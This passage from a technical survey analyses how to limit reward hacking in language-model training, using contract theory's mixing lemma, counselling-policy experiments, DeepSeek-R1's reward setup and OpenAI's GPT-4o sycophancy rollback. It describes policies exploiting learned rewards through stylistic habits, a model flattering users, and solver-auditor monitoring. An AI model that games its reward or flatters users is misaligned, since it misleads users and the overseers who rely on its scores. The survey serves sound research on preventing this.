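| Counselling (1 to 6) | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Story writing (0 to 100) | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The penalties prevented most of the decline and raised the peak, so the method did better than stopping training at the peak would have without them. The learned reward ended lower, at 0.92 instead of 1.00 for counselling, as expected if some of the reward without penalties had come from the habits. The penalties also helped in whole conversations with a simulated patient, and when combined with the repaired reward model.

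GLM 5.2 was also the judge in the main counselling results, so the policy might just have learned to avoid what that model scores low. But with a different judge, Kimi-K3, the gap in the last quarter was just as large, 4.05 against 3.59. Much of the improvement was in style. The biggest gain, from 2.52 to 3.66, was on a scale that measures natural, unrepetitive language, while clinical accuracy and competence rose only from 3.54 to 3.73.

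Neither language model is a trusted grader, because nobody established that its verdicts are correct. The method probably works because the two models have easier tasks than the reward model. Checking whether a reply opens with "Okay" or asks three questions at once is easier than judging whether it is good counselling. The proposing model also compares many responses, so it can detect repetition.

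The method has the same weakness as a weighted sum, because a habit that raises the learned score by more than 0.5 still increases the total reward after one penalty. The most common habits persisted at low rates until the end of training. The method also acts only after a habit has spread far enough to appear in several sampled responses. Until it added a penalty for beginning with "Okay", the share of replies that did so grew just as it had without penalties. And it can't find an error that the language models share with the reward model, such as a plausible but false medical claim.

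### Two production cases

DeepSeek limited its reward model mainly by separating it from the trusted graders. In the final reinforcement-learning stage of R1, rule-based programs graded responses to prompts with checkable answers, and reward models graded responses to general prompts, so a pleasing tone couldn't make up for a wrong answer to a math problem. DeepSeek also used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps. As a reason, *DeepSeek-R1* cites a run with the helpfulness reward model in which the learned reward kept rising while the policy's performance on competitive programming problems fell.

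This arrangement protects the checkable tasks from direct interference, but both kinds of prompt train the same network, so habits from general prompts can still spread. The only protection on the general prompts was the short duration. DeepSeek published no comparison of different durations, so its choice of 400 steps suggests what the company considered prudent but doesn't show that this duration is safe.

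Adding a reward can upset a combination that had worked, as happened with GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users, and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

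This explanation is plausible if the rewards are combined in a weighted sum. Suppose the primary reward lowers a flattering reply's score by 1 and user ratings raise it by 1.5. Flattery then increases the total reward once the ratings have more than two thirds of the primary reward's weight, even if the primary reward itself hasn't changed. OpenAI didn't publish the reward weights or an experiment that removed only the new reward, so the explanation remains the company's own diagnosis. The primary reward was probably also at least partly learned, which would make this a case of using one imperfect grader to limit another.

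OpenAI's automated evaluations and its trials with a small group of users both looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Although some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, the company released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

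## What does contract theory prove about mixing in the true objective?

The weighted sums in the previous section had no general guarantee, and a weight that was safe for one model failed for another. Contract theory, which studies how one person can pay another for results when she can't watch the work, does have a guarantee for a similar mixture. That mixture adds a small share of the payer's own reward to a slightly wrong payment scheme. Like a reward model, such a scheme assigns a number to each outcome.

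### Paying for outcomes

In the hidden-action model, a principal hires an agent, who chooses one of several actions. Action i costs him c_i and leads to each possible outcome with some probability. The principal never sees the action, only the outcome, which is worth r to her. She therefore commits in advance to a contract, which sets a payment p for each outcome. If R_i and p_i are the average reward and the average payment under action i, then

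- the agent's utility is p_i − c_i
- the principal's payoff is R_i − p_i

The agent takes the action that gives him the highest utility. If several actions tie, by assumption he takes the one the principal prefers. At least one action costs nothing, so he can always decline to work.

Payments to the agent can't be negative, a rule known as limited liability. Walton and Carroll (2022) point out in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models* that without this rule, the principal could "sell the firm" to the agent. He would pay her a fixed fee and keep the whole reward, so he would bear every consequence of his choice. With limited liability, she can't charge that fee, so handing over the whole reward would leave her with nothing, and she has to give him only part of it.

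Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give an example with three actions and outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7:

| Action | Cost | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| High effort | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 |

The best contract pays 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing otherwise. The agent then earns 2.5 on average from high effort and 1.5 from moderate effort, which leaves him 0.5 either way after the cost of effort. He breaks the tie in the principal's favour by choosing high effort, so her average payoff is 6 − 2.5 = 3.5.

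If she pays 2.99 instead of 3, high effort leaves the agent with 0.492 and moderate effort with 0.495, so he switches to moderate effort. Her payoff falls by almost 1, to about 2.5.

The example is typical. To get an action as cheaply as possible, the principal lowers payments until another action becomes equally attractive to the agent, or until they can go no lower. The best contract therefore usually lies right at the edge of a jump. Paying slightly too much is much less serious than paying slightly too little. If she pays 3.01, the agent still chooses high effort and her payoff is 3.49. But in a larger problem, with many outcomes and many alternative actions that tempt the agent, she may not know which payments to raise.

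### Contracts that are almost right

Suppose the principal wants action i. A contract is δ-incentive-compatible for this action if the agent can gain at most δ by choosing another one:

p_i − c_i ≥ p_k − c_k − δ, for every action k.

With δ = 0, the contract is incentive-compatible. The meaning of δ depends on the units, so from here on they are scaled so that no action has an average reward above 1. In the example, dividing every amount by 7 does this. The contract that pays 2.99 is then δ-incentive-compatible for high effort with δ = 0.0005.

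Such contracts arise when the exact solution is too hard to compute. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020), in *The Complexity of Contracts*, study an agent who may sell any subset of m products, which gives 2^m possible outcomes. Even when the agent has only three actions, finding the best incentive-compatible contract is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP. But for any fixed number of actions, their algorithm finds a δ-incentive-compatible contract that promises the principal at least as much as the best exact one, in time polynomial in m and 1/δ.

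That promise depends on the agent's goodwill, because the principal receives the promised amount only if the agent takes the intended action and gives up a gain of up to δ. Some agents might do so, and the same paper cites evidence that employees give their employers more effort than their contracts reward. But an agent who maximises his utility will instead take his best alternative, which may be very bad for the principal.

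### The mixing lemma

The remedy in *The Complexity of Contracts* is to replace p by

(1 − √δ) · p + √δ · r.

For each outcome, the agent now gets slightly less than before under p, plus a small share of what the outcome is worth to the principal. If P = R_i − p_i is the payoff that the original contract promised, the lemma guarantees her at least

(1 − √δ) · P − (√δ − δ),

even though the agent now does whatever suits him best.

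To see why, take any weight λ between 0 and 1 and the contract (1 − λ)p + λr. Under this contract, action k gives the agent

(1 − λ)p_k + λR_k − c_k = (p_k − c_k) + λ(R_k − p_k).

The first bracket on the right is the agent's utility under the old contract, and the second is the principal's payoff under it. The agent therefore acts as if he were maximising his old utility plus λ times her old payoff.

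Let k be the action he chooses. Since he prefers it to the intended action i,

(p_k − c_k) + λ(R_k − p_k) ≥ (p_i − c_i) + λ(R_i − p_i).

The old contract was δ-incentive-compatible, so p_k − c_k exceeds p_i − c_i by at most δ. Subtracting gives λ(R_k − p_k) ≥ λ(R_i − p_i) − δ, or

R_k − p_k ≥ P − δ/λ.

An action that tempts the agent by at most δ can thus cost the principal at most δ/λ of her old payoff. She also has to pay for the new incentive. Her payoff under the mixed contract is R_k − (1 − λ)p_k − λR_k, which equals (1 − λ)(R_k − p_k), so it is at least

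(1 − λ)(P − δ/λ).

Setting λ = √δ gives the bound in the lemma. The published proof measures the agent's tolerance as a fraction of his payment, but reaches the same bound.

In the three-action example, the weight for the faulty contract is √0.00048, or about 0.022. The mixed contract pays 0, 0.02 and 3.08 for the three outcomes. The agent returns to high effort, and the principal's payoff is 3.43, compared with 2.5 under the faulty contract and 3.5 under the best one. The lemma guarantees only 3.28. A principal who knew the exact costs would have paid 3. She doesn't need to know them to mix contracts, as long as she knows δ and can observe what each outcome is worth to her.

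The lemma protects the principal's payoff but doesn't guarantee that the agent takes the intended action. Suppose two actions produce the same outcomes with the same probabilities, but one costs the agent 0.005 more. No contract can make the agent choose the costlier action, because payments depend only on outcomes. A contract can still be δ-incentive-compatible for the costlier action with δ = 0.01. Under the mixed contract, the agent will choose the cheaper action, and the principal loses nothing.

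### Why the square root?

The proof contains two opposing costs. A larger λ gives away more of the principal's reward, and a smaller one leaves more room for harmful actions. For an original payoff of 1, the total loss is at most

λ + δ/λ − δ.

With δ = 0.01 the bound is:

| Weight on r, λ | Given to the agent, λ | Left open to bad actions, δ/λ − δ | Largest total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
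| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

The sum λ + δ/λ is smallest when its two terms are equal, at λ = √δ. The largest possible loss is then 2√δ − δ. For δ = 0.0001, the weight is 0.01 and the loss is at most 0.0199. Because this maximum shrinks roughly with √δ, making the contract a hundred times more accurate reduces it only about tenfold. Choosing a weight that is wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction does little harm, but a weight of δ, the size of the error itself, gives no guarantee.

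If the original payoff P is well below 1, the principal gives away less at each weight, so the best weight is larger. As long as P exceeds δ, the best weight is λ = √(δ/P), which guarantees a payoff of (√P − √δ)². For P = 0.25 and δ = 0.01, the best weight is 0.2 and guarantees a payoff of 0.16, whereas a weight of √δ guarantees 0.135.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

The subtracted term can't be replaced by a guarantee that the principal keeps, say, 99% of her payoff whenever δ is small enough. Suppose effort costs the agent 0.99 and produces a reward of 1, while doing nothing costs and produces 0. An incentive-compatible contract that induces effort has to pay 0.99, which leaves the principal with 0.01. With δ = 0.01, a δ-incentive-compatible contract needs to pay only 0.98, which would leave her with 0.02, twice as much, if the agent exerts effort.

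In that example the agent works at a loss, which a real agent might refuse to do. *The Complexity of Contracts* therefore gives a subtler case, in which he never expects to lose money. For every δ up to ½, however small, it constructs a problem where a δ-incentive-compatible contract can earn at least 4/3 of what the best exact contract can. When δ = 0.01 and the largest average reward is scaled to 1, the two payoffs are 0.0132 and 0.0099, so the gap is only about δ/3. The construction proves that a guarantee has to subtract something, but not that the amount has to be anywhere near √δ.

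A problem with many finely graded actions does require a loss of that order. Let the agent choose any probability q of success between 0.862 and 1, at a cost of

q − K − K · log(q/K), where K = 0.862.

Success is worth 1 to the principal, and certain success costs the agent 0.01. A contract that pays him nothing is therefore 0.01-incentive-compatible with certain success, which would give her the full 1. If she pays him a share α of the reward, he raises the probability of success q until one more unit would cost him α, which happens at q = K/(1 − α). She keeps the share 1 − α, so her payoff is K for every α until q reaches 1. Beyond that point, paying more only lowers her payoff. With only two outcomes, no other kind of contract does better, so the best exact contract earns her K = 0.862. Her loss is 0.138, within the lemma's limit of 0.19. For small δ, the loss in this family is about √(2δ),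 so no general bound on the loss can shrink faster than √δ.

### When the agent makes the mistakes

The results so far assume a slightly wrong contract and an agent who responds to it perfectly. Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, instead start from an optimal contract and let the agent choose any action whose utility to him is within δ of the best available, since he may have misread the contract or miscalculated. The principal prepares for whichever of these actions is worst for her.

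The same mixture works. If she adds r with a weight of √δ, her payoff is at most 2√δ − δ below that of the best contract with a perfect agent. The proof hardly changes. Under the mixed contract the agent's choice k now satisfies

(p_k − c_k) + λ(R_k − p_k) ≥ (p_i − c_i) + λ(R_i − p_i) − δ,

and since the original contract made i his best action, p_k − c_k is no larger than p_i − c_i. This again gives R_k − p_k ≥ P − δ/λ. An error in the contract and an error by the agent therefore have the same effect, and the two simply add up. If the contract is off by δ₁ and the agent by δ₂, the bound holds with δ₁ + δ₂ in place of δ.

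Bacchiocchi and colleagues also show that no other contract can do much better in general. In their example, all actions are free to the agent and differ only in how often they fail, and success is worth 1. A perfect agent needs no payment at all, because he breaks ties in the principal's favour, and she earns 1. Suppose instead that the agent can err by δ and she pays him a share α of the reward. An action that fails with probability f costs him αf compared with one that never fails, so he may choose any f below δ/α. In the worst case she is left with about

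(1 − α)(1 − δ/α) = 1 + δ − α − δ/α.

This is largest at α = √δ, where it equals the lemma's bound of 1 − 2√δ + δ. With 2n + 1 actions instead of a continuous range, the best contract exceeds the bound by at most √δ/n. For δ = 0.01 and 21 actions, no contract guarantees the principal more than 0.82, and mixing guarantees 0.81.

Many individual problems are less severe than the worst case, and a principal who knows all the costs and probabilities doesn't have to rely on it. Bacchiocchi and colleagues give an algorithm that computes the best robust contract in polynomial time. Comparable problems are intractable in other games where one side commits first, and in some of those games the leader's payoff can drop suddenly as the follower's tolerance for error grows. With contracts, the principal's payoff always changes continuously as the agent's tolerance grows, because she can reduce her loss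 from his mistakes by paying him in proportion to her own reward.

### How much do more data help?

A principal who estimates the outcome probabilities from n observations will typically have errors that shrink like 1/√n. If δ shrinks at that rate, the lemma's loss of about 2√δ shrinks like n^(−1/4). This rate is a derivation from the lemma and not a published theorem. With δ equal to 1/√n, it gives:

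| Observations n | δ | Weight on r | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.062 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0199 |

Halving the loss takes about 16 times as much data. The weight on r should also fall as data accumulate, but slowly.

The assumption about δ has a basis in *The Complexity of Contracts*. In its black-box model, the principal knows the costs and rewards but not the probabilities, and she learns about an action only by sampling its outcomes. Suppose there are k actions and every outcome has a probability of at least η under each of them. If she samples each action

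3 · log(2k/(ηγ)) / (ηε²)

times, then with probability at least 1 − γ she can compute a contract that is 4ε-incentive-compatible and promises a payoff within 5ε of the best exact contract. So δ is 4ε, and ε shrinks like one over the square root of the number of samples. Applying the mixing lemma to this contract gives an exact guarantee with a total loss of at most 4√ε + ε.

With ten actions, η = 1%, 95% confidence and ε = 0.01, the formula requires about 32 million samples of each action, and the combined loss can still be as large as 0.41. A worst-case formula like this almost certainly overstates what a typical problem needs, but the number of samples does depend on rare outcomes, growing in proportion to 1/η.

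*The Complexity of Contracts* also proves that some such dependence is inevitable. Consider two products that rarely sell. When the agent makes an effort, one sells about 2.4 times as often as without effort, and the other sells less often by the same factor. The best contract pays only when the first product sells alone, because that is the strongest evidence of effort. But the principal doesn't know which product is which, and she has no evidence until one of them sells in her samples of outcomes under effort. Without knowing, she can guarantee at most about 86% of the optimal payoff. To do better with 95% confidence, she may need at least 0.33/√η samples, where η is the chance that both products sell at once. That is 333 samples when η is one in a million, and about 33,000 when it is one in ten billion.

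This limit covers every contract with δ up to 0.01, so mixing in r can't remove it. The difficulty is that outcomes are both what the principal wants and her evidence about what the agent did. A rare outcome can contribute almost nothing to her average reward and still be the best evidence she has.

If the principal can choose contracts as she goes, she may learn much faster than n^(−1/4). *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) considers an agent who either works or shirks, with known outcome probabilities but an unknown cost of effort. If the principal offers the contract that is optimal for an estimated cost, an agent whose true cost is even slightly higher will shirk. The paper's algorithm estimates the cost by binary search, halving the remaining uncertainty at each step, and then mixes r into the final contract.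 After L steps the loss per round is of order 2^(−L)/λ + λ, the same trade-off as in the lemma. Choosing λ to balance the two terms gives a loss of order 2^(−L/2), which still shrinks exponentially with L. Over T rounds the total loss grows only like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can achieve a slower rate.

### Why a fixed share is safe

The mixing lemma uses r as a small correction, whereas a linear contract pays the agent a fixed share α of the reward and nothing else, like a sales commission or a music royalty. Linear contracts are far more common in practice than the finely tuned contracts that are often optimal in theory. One explanation is that linear contracts work well even when the principal knows little.

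In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll analysed a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions but suspects that he has others. Walton and Carroll illustrate his argument with an agent who receives a quarter of the output. Suppose the principal knows of one action that would give the agent an average utility of at least 1,500. Whatever he does must be at least as good for him. His utility is his pay minus the cost of his effort, which is never negative, so his average pay must also be at least 1,500. The principal keeps the other three quarters of the output, so her average payoff is at least 4,500, whatever other actions the agent has.

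For a known action with average reward R and cost c, the same reasoning guarantees the principal

(1 − α)(R − c/α).

This guarantee is largest at α = √(c/R), where it equals (√R − √c)². In the three-action example, high effort gives the best guarantee: a share of 58% secures a payoff of at least 1.07. The tuned contract that pays 3 for the outcome worth 7 has a lower guarantee. Suppose the agent discovers a free action that produces 7 slightly more than one time in six and 0 otherwise. That action pays him a little over 0.5 on average, so he prefers it to working, and the principal's expected payoff drops from 3.5 to 0.67. Carroll proved that no contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one.

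Walton and Carroll show that the result extends to many kinds of organisation if the agent's side can always find the best-paid way to produce a given average output, and if its behaviour responds consistently to changes in pay. The result can fail when the principal hires a supervisor who knows no more than the principal and who prepares for the supervisor's own worst case when contracting with the agent.

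Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2019) reached a similar conclusion for a principal who instead knows every action, its cost and its average reward, but not how the outcomes are distributed around that average. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, gives a short argument for the case of a single output between 0 and some maximum. For any contract, one possibility is that every action leads only to the two extreme outcomes, with probabilities that match its known average. A straight-line contract that matches the original's payments at those extremes pays the same in this case, so the agent behaves in the same way. Its average payment for each action depends only on that action's average output, so the principal's payoff is the same under every other distribution with the same averages. The straight-line contract therefore does at least as well as the original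 does in its worst case. If it pays something even when output is zero, the principal can drop that fixed payment, which the agent would have received whatever he did.

In the three-action example, the principal earns 3.5 from the contract that pays 3 for the best outcome, if the table of probabilities is right. If outcomes are instead always 0 or 7, with each action's average unchanged, the agent switches to moderate effort and the principal earns 2.29. A contract that gives the agent half of the outcome earns the principal 3 in both cases.

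Zuo's main theorem extends the result to agents who divide their effort among several tasks, where outcomes no longer lie on a line, so there are no two extremes to connect. He considers the highest average payment the agent could receive for each combination of average results, and finds the effort at which this payment most exceeds the agent's cost. A plane that touches the graph of highest payments at that point defines a contract with a fixed price for each task. Under some distribution with the right averages, this contract gives the agent the same pay and leads to the same effort as the original. The proof assumes that costs rise ever more steeply with effort.

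Linear contracts are also easier to learn. Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, studies a principal who wants the best share for a whole population of agents and can work out how a random sample of them would respond to any share. Høgsgaard proves that the error shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size, regardless of the number of actions or outcomes. Earlier bounds that held for all shares at once grew with the number of actions. The proof uses the fact that a larger share never lowers the average reward an agent produces. With the stated constants, which Høgsgaard did not try to reduce, an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 3 million sampled agents. The rate is much faster than n^(−1/4), but Høgsgaard measures the error against the best linear contract, not the best contract of any kind.

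The survey by Dütting and colleagues reports an even sharper contrast between linear and general contracts when the principal can only offer contracts and watch outcomes. For linear contracts, the best possible total loss over S rounds grows like S^(2/3). For general contracts with m outcomes, the total loss on the hardest problems grows at least as fast as S^(1 − 1/(m+2)) under any algorithm. Ignoring constants, the average loss per round after a million rounds with ten outcomes is 0.01 for linear contracts and 0.32 for general ones in these hard cases. These cases need a number of actions that grows exponentially with m, so many practical problems are probably easier.

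The survey attributes the difference to the existence of a safe direction. If the principal sets the share slightly too high, she loses only the small extra amount she pays. In the three-action example, a share of 25% induces moderate effort and earns her 3. At 26% she earns 2.96, but at 24% the agent stops working and she earns nothing. A general contract sets many payments, and usually only some combinations of changes to them are safe. Moving the payments towards r is always safe, by the argument behind the mixing lemma.

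### What a fixed share can forfeit

In the three-action example, the best linear contract earns 3 and the best contract earns 3.5. The survey reports a 2019 theorem that, with n actions, the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best linear one. If the highest average reward is H times the lowest, the largest possible ratio grows only like log H, and the same holds if the highest cost is H times the lowest. A linear contract therefore loses a lot only when the agent has many actions that differ enormously in both reward and cost.

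An example with three actions shows how this happens. Suppose their average rewards are 1, 100 and 10,000, and their costs to the agent are 0, 98.01 and 9,997.02. A linear contract has to give the agent 99% of the reward to get him to take the second action, and 99.99% to get him to take the third. The principal keeps 1 on average whichever action he takes. If some outcome is strong enough evidence of the third action, a contract that pays mainly for that outcome can leave her with nearly 3.

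Linear contracts can guarantee more when the agent tolerates small losses. *The Complexity of Contracts* proves that, whatever the number of actions, some δ-incentive-compatible linear contract gives the principal a constant fraction of the largest possible total surplus. For δ = 0.1, the guaranteed fraction is about 6.3%. That is small, but linear contracts can't guarantee any fixed fraction when the agent tolerates no loss.

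Mixing r into a tuned contract avoids most of the sacrifice if the weight suits the payoff. In the last example, the tuned contract earns only 0.0003 in units where the largest average reward is 1. With a weight of √δ, the lemma guarantees nothing when δ is above about one in ten million, because the subtracted term then exceeds the whole payoff. With a weight of √(δ/P), the lemma guarantees the principal about 2 of her original 3 at δ = 0.00001, twice as much as any linear contract earns.

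## When does the contract-theory guarantee apply to a reward model?

The proof of the mixing lemma compares two options open to an optimiser, and nothing in that comparison depends on employment or money. A policy in training is also an optimiser, so the terms translate as follows:

| Contract theory | Reward model |
|---|---|
| The agent's action | The policy π that training produces |
| An outcome | A response |
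| The payment p | The learned reward r̂ |
| What the outcome is worth to the principal | The trusted grader's verdict g |
| The agent's cost c | The KL penalty, c = β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
| δ, the most the agent can gain by leaving the intended action | ε, the most a policy can gain in r̂ − c over a good policy |

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar mapping, in which the reward model is the contract, the language model is the agent, and a limited range of rewards replaces limited liability. The principal values responses by the learned reward itself, so the mapping does not include a trusted grader.

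Reward-model training differs from the contract setting in two ways. First, payments and outcomes in a contract are both measured in money, but a learned score and a pass or fail have no common unit. If a developer multiplies r̂ by ten, ε also grows tenfold, so a mixing weight of 0.1 has no meaning until somebody decides how many points of r̂ a pass is worth. Second, effort is a real burden to an employee, whereas developers choose β themselves and may not care about c at all.

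### The translated bound

The following bound adapts the lemma to training. It takes only a few lines of algebra, but it is not a published theorem.

Let r̂(π), g(π) and c(π) be a policy's averages. Suppose that some good policy π₀ comes within ε of the highest r̂ − c that any available policy can reach. Let π_λ be the policy that maximises

(1 − λ)r̂ + λg − c = (1 − λ)(r̂ − c) + λ(g − c).

Since π_λ does at least as well on this objective as π₀, any ground it loses on the second part it must make up on the first:

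λ · [loss in g − c] ≤ (1 − λ) · [gain in r̂ − c] ≤ (1 − λ)ε.

Dividing by λ gives

loss in g − c ≤ ε(1 − λ)/λ.

With ε = δ and λ = √δ, the right side is √δ − δ, the amount that Dütting and colleagues subtract in their lemma. The lemma's other loss, the factor 1 − √δ, comes from the share of the reward paid to the agent. A policy receives no payment, so that factor disappears.

The bound requires only that a good policy score close to the highest achievable value on the learned reward r̂, which need not be accurate anywhere.

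### Small weights and large overestimates

Take two responses and ignore the KL penalty. The exploit leads by ε on the learned reward and trails by Δ on the trusted one. The good response wins when λΔ exceeds (1 − λ)ε, or

λ > ε/(ε + Δ).

With Δ = 1, the required weight depends on ε as follows:

| Exploit's lead on the learned reward, ε | Weight needed on the trusted grader |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
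| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.91 |

The third row is the South African prompt, where C leads B by 4. A small weight on g is therefore enough to settle near-ties, but correcting a large overestimate requires a reward that consists mostly of g. The general bound, ε(1 − λ)/λ, is tight because at the threshold the exploit ties for first place and the loss is Δ, which equals the bound.

If r̂ is within e of g on every response, the mixture is within (1 − λ)e of g, so the loss is at most 2(1 − λ)e. Under the same assumption, ε can be as large as 2e, which makes the translated bound weaker by a factor of 1/λ. The translated bound is tighter only when ε is below 2λe, which happens when the reward model's large errors don't affect which policies score highest. Suppose the model's largest error is to score one very bad response 6 points too low (e = 6), but a good policy scores only 0.01 below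 the top-scoring one (ε = 0.01). At λ = 0.1, the uniform bound allows a loss of 10.8 and the translated bound allows a loss of 0.09.

A little evidence suggests that real exploits can be near-ties, earning only slightly more learned reward than better behaviour. When Baldo and colleagues penalised their counselling policy's habits, its learned reward ended at 0.92 instead of 1.00, while its benchmark score in the last quarter of training was 0.45 higher. If that benchmark were the trusted grader, with its scale unchanged, the threshold would be 0.08/(0.08 + 0.45), or about 0.15. This is a rough indication at best, because longer training might well have widened the gap in learned reward.

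### How large is ε?

With a KL penalty, ε has an exact formula. On one prompt, a policy's r̂ − c falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from π_β, the exact solution for r̂ alone. So

ε = β · KL(π₀ ‖ π_β).

Suppose exploits make up a share s of π_β's responses, and let π₀ be the policy that remains when one deletes them and rescales the rest. Its divergence from π_β is log(1/(1 − s)), which gives

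ε = β · log(1/(1 − s)).

On the South African prompt the values are:

| β | Share of C when training on r̂ alone | ε | Weight that limits the loss in g − c to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 7.4% | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 3.4 | 0.97 |

A strong KL penalty keeps exploits rare and ε small, so a modest λ is enough for the trusted grader.

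A developer could also use the formula to estimate ε by training on r̂ alone, having the trusted grader check a few hundred of the resulting responses, and calculating ε from the share s that fail. If training stopped long before the exact solution, s will be too low, and so will the estimate. The developer also has to calculate the logarithm for each prompt before averaging, rather than average the shares first. If half the prompts have s = 84% and the other half have s = 0, ε at β = 0.5 is 0.46, but using the average share of 42% would give 0.27.

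Held-out accuracy can't replace this check, because ε depends on the best score that any reachable policy can get. Suppose an exploit has a reference probability of one in a billion and a learned reward 5 points above that of every other response. Then ε is about 5 − β · log(1,000,000,000) when that number is clearly positive, and close to zero when it is clearly negative. This makes ε about 0.00001 at β = 0.5 and 2.9 at β = 0.1, though the exploit adds almost nothing to the average error in either case. Weakening the penalty can therefore turn a nearly perfect guarantee into a nearly worthless one without any change in the reward model.

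This is a coverage problem, which Dann and colleagues propose to solve with a worst-case objective. But they acknowledge that the error they want to minimise is unknown in RLHF, so only human feedback can reveal it.

### Is the trusted grader right about what the policy writes?

The bound limits the loss in g − c, but developers care about the true reward r. Converting it to a bound on the loss in r adds a term equal to how much more g overrates the trained policy than the good one. If g's average error is at most h on each policy, this extra loss is at most 2h, and no choice of λ reduces it.

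A grader that is never wrong can still be too narrow. On the South African prompt, g passes both the bare answer A and the helpful answer B. At β = 0.5, the exact solution for the mixture gives:

| λ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 14.1% | 84.0% | −0.70 |
| 0.25 | 13.0% | 58.3% | 28.6% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 26.2% | 71.0% | 2.9% | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 40.1% | 59.7% | 0.1% | 0.60 |
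| 1 | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.01% | 0.50 |

True reward peaks near λ = 0.53. Raising λ further gains almost nothing from suppressing C and loses the learned model's correct preference for B. At λ = 1, the translated bound guarantees no loss in g − c, but the policy is about as good as it was before training.

If g wrongly passes an answer X and also passes a correct answer Y, its scores for the two cancel, and their rewards differ only by (1 − λ)(r̂(X) − r̂(Y)). A larger λ therefore weakens the learned model's influence but never reverses which answer the reward favors. With λ = 1, the exact solution keeps X and Y in the same proportion as the reference policy.

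Real training does not always follow that proportion. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reviews two conflicting sets of evidence on programs that check answers. In one, training tolerates checker noise of up to 20%, and any exploitation comes from the starting model. In the other, training amplifies exploits that were initially only trace contamination, and systematic checker errors cause delays, plateaus or collapse. The paper's own experiments suggest that sharing one network across prompts explains part of the conflict. Exploitation increased when the same wrong pattern worked on more prompts, at every learning rate for which training converged. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model.

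The kind of error a trusted grader makes matters at least as much as how often it makes errors. A tired expert who makes scattered mistakes on 5% of responses may be safer than a program that makes the same mistake on 1% of them.

A further difficulty arises when the trusted grader is itself in training. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) draws on the economics of law enforcement to study a solver and an auditor that learn together. The solver gains Ω from a persuasive wrong answer and loses D if the auditor catches it. The auditor receives a reward for each catch and a penalty for each audit and each false alarm. In the mixed equilibrium, the auditor checks a fraction Ω/D of the answers, which is 10% when Ω = 1 and D = 10. Doubling D cuts the checks to 5% but does not change the solver's rate of good answers, because that rate depends only on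 the auditor's rewards and penalties.

The equilibrium is also unstable, so Agarwal and colleagues keep changing the rewards during training. A search procedure tries different reward settings and keeps those that do best on the principal's own measure of value. On programming tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced hallucinations by up to 52% compared with the best baselines. The lemma assumes g is fixed, so it doesn't apply to an auditor that stops checking once the policy seems well behaved.

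### Does training maximise the mixture?

Suppose training stops at a policy that falls short of the best possible mixed objective by η. The same algebra then gives

loss in g − c ≤ ((1 − λ)ε + η)/λ.

A small λ magnifies this shortfall. With λ = 0.01, missing the maximum by 0.01 can lower g − c by as much as 1, while with λ = 0.5 it lowers g − c by at most 0.02. Bacchiocchi and colleagues found the corresponding effect for agents who respond imperfectly to a contract. In their setting, δ is given, so the principal can choose the contract to suit it. Developers, however, rarely know η, because they can't compute the maximum of the mixed objective for a language model.

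Some algorithms also optimize something other than average reward. GRPO is one, because it divides advantages by their standard deviation. One case of Li and colleagues' three-behaviour model has an easy reward worth 0.9 times as much as correctness, and serious attempts that are correct 70% of the time when they don't earn the easy reward. The policy would get the highest average reward by always taking the shortcut, but exact GRPO updates settle on a mixture of shortcuts and serious attempts, which happens to be a better outcome.

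Mixing the two rewards probably did harm in the same researchers' experiments. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the flawed reward for negative answers, the smaller model came to give negative answers almost every time, which earned it at most about 0.14 per response. The policy trained on correctness alone solved 48% of problems within four attempts, so it was probably right in well over 15% of single attempts, which would earn it more under the same weights. If so, a better policy for the mixture existed and training moved away from it. The translated bound doesn't cover this failure, because it assumes a policy that maximises the mixture.

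### What replaces the square root?

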